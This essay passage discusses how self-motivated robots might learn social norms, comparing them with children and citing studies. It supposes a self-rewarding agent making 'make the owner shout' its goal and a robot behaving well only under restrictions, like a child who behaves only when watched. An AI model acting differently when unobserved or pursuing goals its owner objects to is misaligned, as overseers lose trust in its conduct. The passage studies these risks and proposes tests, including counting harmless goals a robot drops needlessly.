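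Relationships let children learn from the longer-term effects of what they do. If a girl breaks her brother's toy, he may refuse to play with her the next day, or she may mend it and be forgiven. A robot that doesn't remember its owner can't learn that she cares about her plates but not the newspapers, and it can't make up for its past mistakes.

Punishment is harder to apply to an autotelic agent than to the agents in the berry game. Those agents lost points that their designers had set them to maximise, whereas an autotelic agent calculates its own reward. An owner's shout is just another event to it unless the designers have made shouting count against the goal. An agent that rewards itself for producing reliable effects might even adopt "make the owner shout" as a goal, as some toddlers seem to.

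Children's weakness also protects other people while they learn. A toddler who wants to empty a cupboard can reach only the bottom shelf, where her parents may have put the saucepans. Designers could similarly restrict a new robot to one room and unbreakable objects, and give it more freedom as it learns. But the robot might behave well only because of the restrictions, like a child who leaves the cakes alone only while her father is in the kitchen.

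Supplying all of these conditions would not guarantee good behaviour, since many people who grew up with them still steal. But engineers can do things that parents can't. They can let a robot practise on thousands of simulated cupboards, test copies of it in different situations and examine its internal activity. They can also change its training and try again, as Kutasov and colleagues did.

### Whose norms, and how much room for odd goals?

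A robot that was good at learning norms would still need to know whose norms to follow. Its owner might be happy for it to empty the cupboard, but her flatmate, who owns half the plates, might not be. Baldassarre and colleagues make the user's purposes central and allow for several users, but they don't specify whose wishes should take priority. In the berry game, the group decides through its punishments, and for Claude, Anthropic decided by writing the constitution.

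Learning from a group would let an agent adapt to local customs. Vinitsky and colleagues imagine human drivers honking at self-driving cars, and the cars using a shared record of the honking to learn how people drive in each city. However, the drivers who honk the most would have the most influence. Vinitsky and colleagues also acknowledge that social norms can discriminate against some people, and an agent that learned only from disapproval could help enforce them.

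An agent could instead be open about its disagreements. Kutasov and colleagues tried several sets of instructions to produce the examples with ethical reasoning. Under the most successful set, the model had to respect society's rules and argue openly against any it found unjust, but leave the final decision to humans. This lets an agent question a bad norm without acting on its own judgement. It doesn't help much when the owner and her flatmate disagree, unless the agent also knows which of them has the right to decide.

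An agent could avoid some unacceptable goals by sticking to those that people often talk about, but it would then miss the odd goals that can lead to useful ideas. It would also confuse what is unusual with what is wrong, as three-year-olds seem to do when they protest that someone is handling a snail shell differently. For a household robot, the possibilities might look like this:

| | People often mention it | Nobody has mentioned it |
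|---|---|---|
| The owner wouldn't mind | Put the cup on the table | Arrange the spare spoons in a spiral |
| The owner would mind | Throw away today's newspaper before she has read it | Empty the cupboard she has just filled |

A robot that relied only on how often people mention something would be right about the cup and the cupboard but wrong about the spoons and the newspaper. It would also need to consider whose things it was using, whether anyone needed them and how easily it could put them back.

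Sigaud and colleagues suggest that teachers could influence either which goals an autotelic agent can represent or how it chooses among them. For odd goals, influencing the choice seems better. If the robot couldn't represent "empty the cupboard", it couldn't ask whether this was allowed, or help when the owner moved house. A robot that could think of the goal but checked before acting might go ahead with the spoons and ask about the cupboard. But it would have to ask sparingly, because an owner who gets twenty questions a day may start saying yes without listening.

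It may also help to let the agent play before people tell it what they want. Sigaud and colleagues cite research suggesting that children develop their own interest in a toy if they can explore it before an adult shows them what to do. A robot could similarly invent goals in a simulated kitchen, where breaking plates does no harm, before learning its owner's preferences. Experiments could test whether this early play leads to more interesting goals or just to destructive habits.

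To test a robot's judgement, researchers could ask people to sort a few hundred invented goals into the four boxes above. The robot would then decide whether to pursue each one, drop it or ask. The researchers should count the harmless odd goals it drops as well as the objectionable ones it pursues, since a robot that did nothing would never pursue an objectionable goal.
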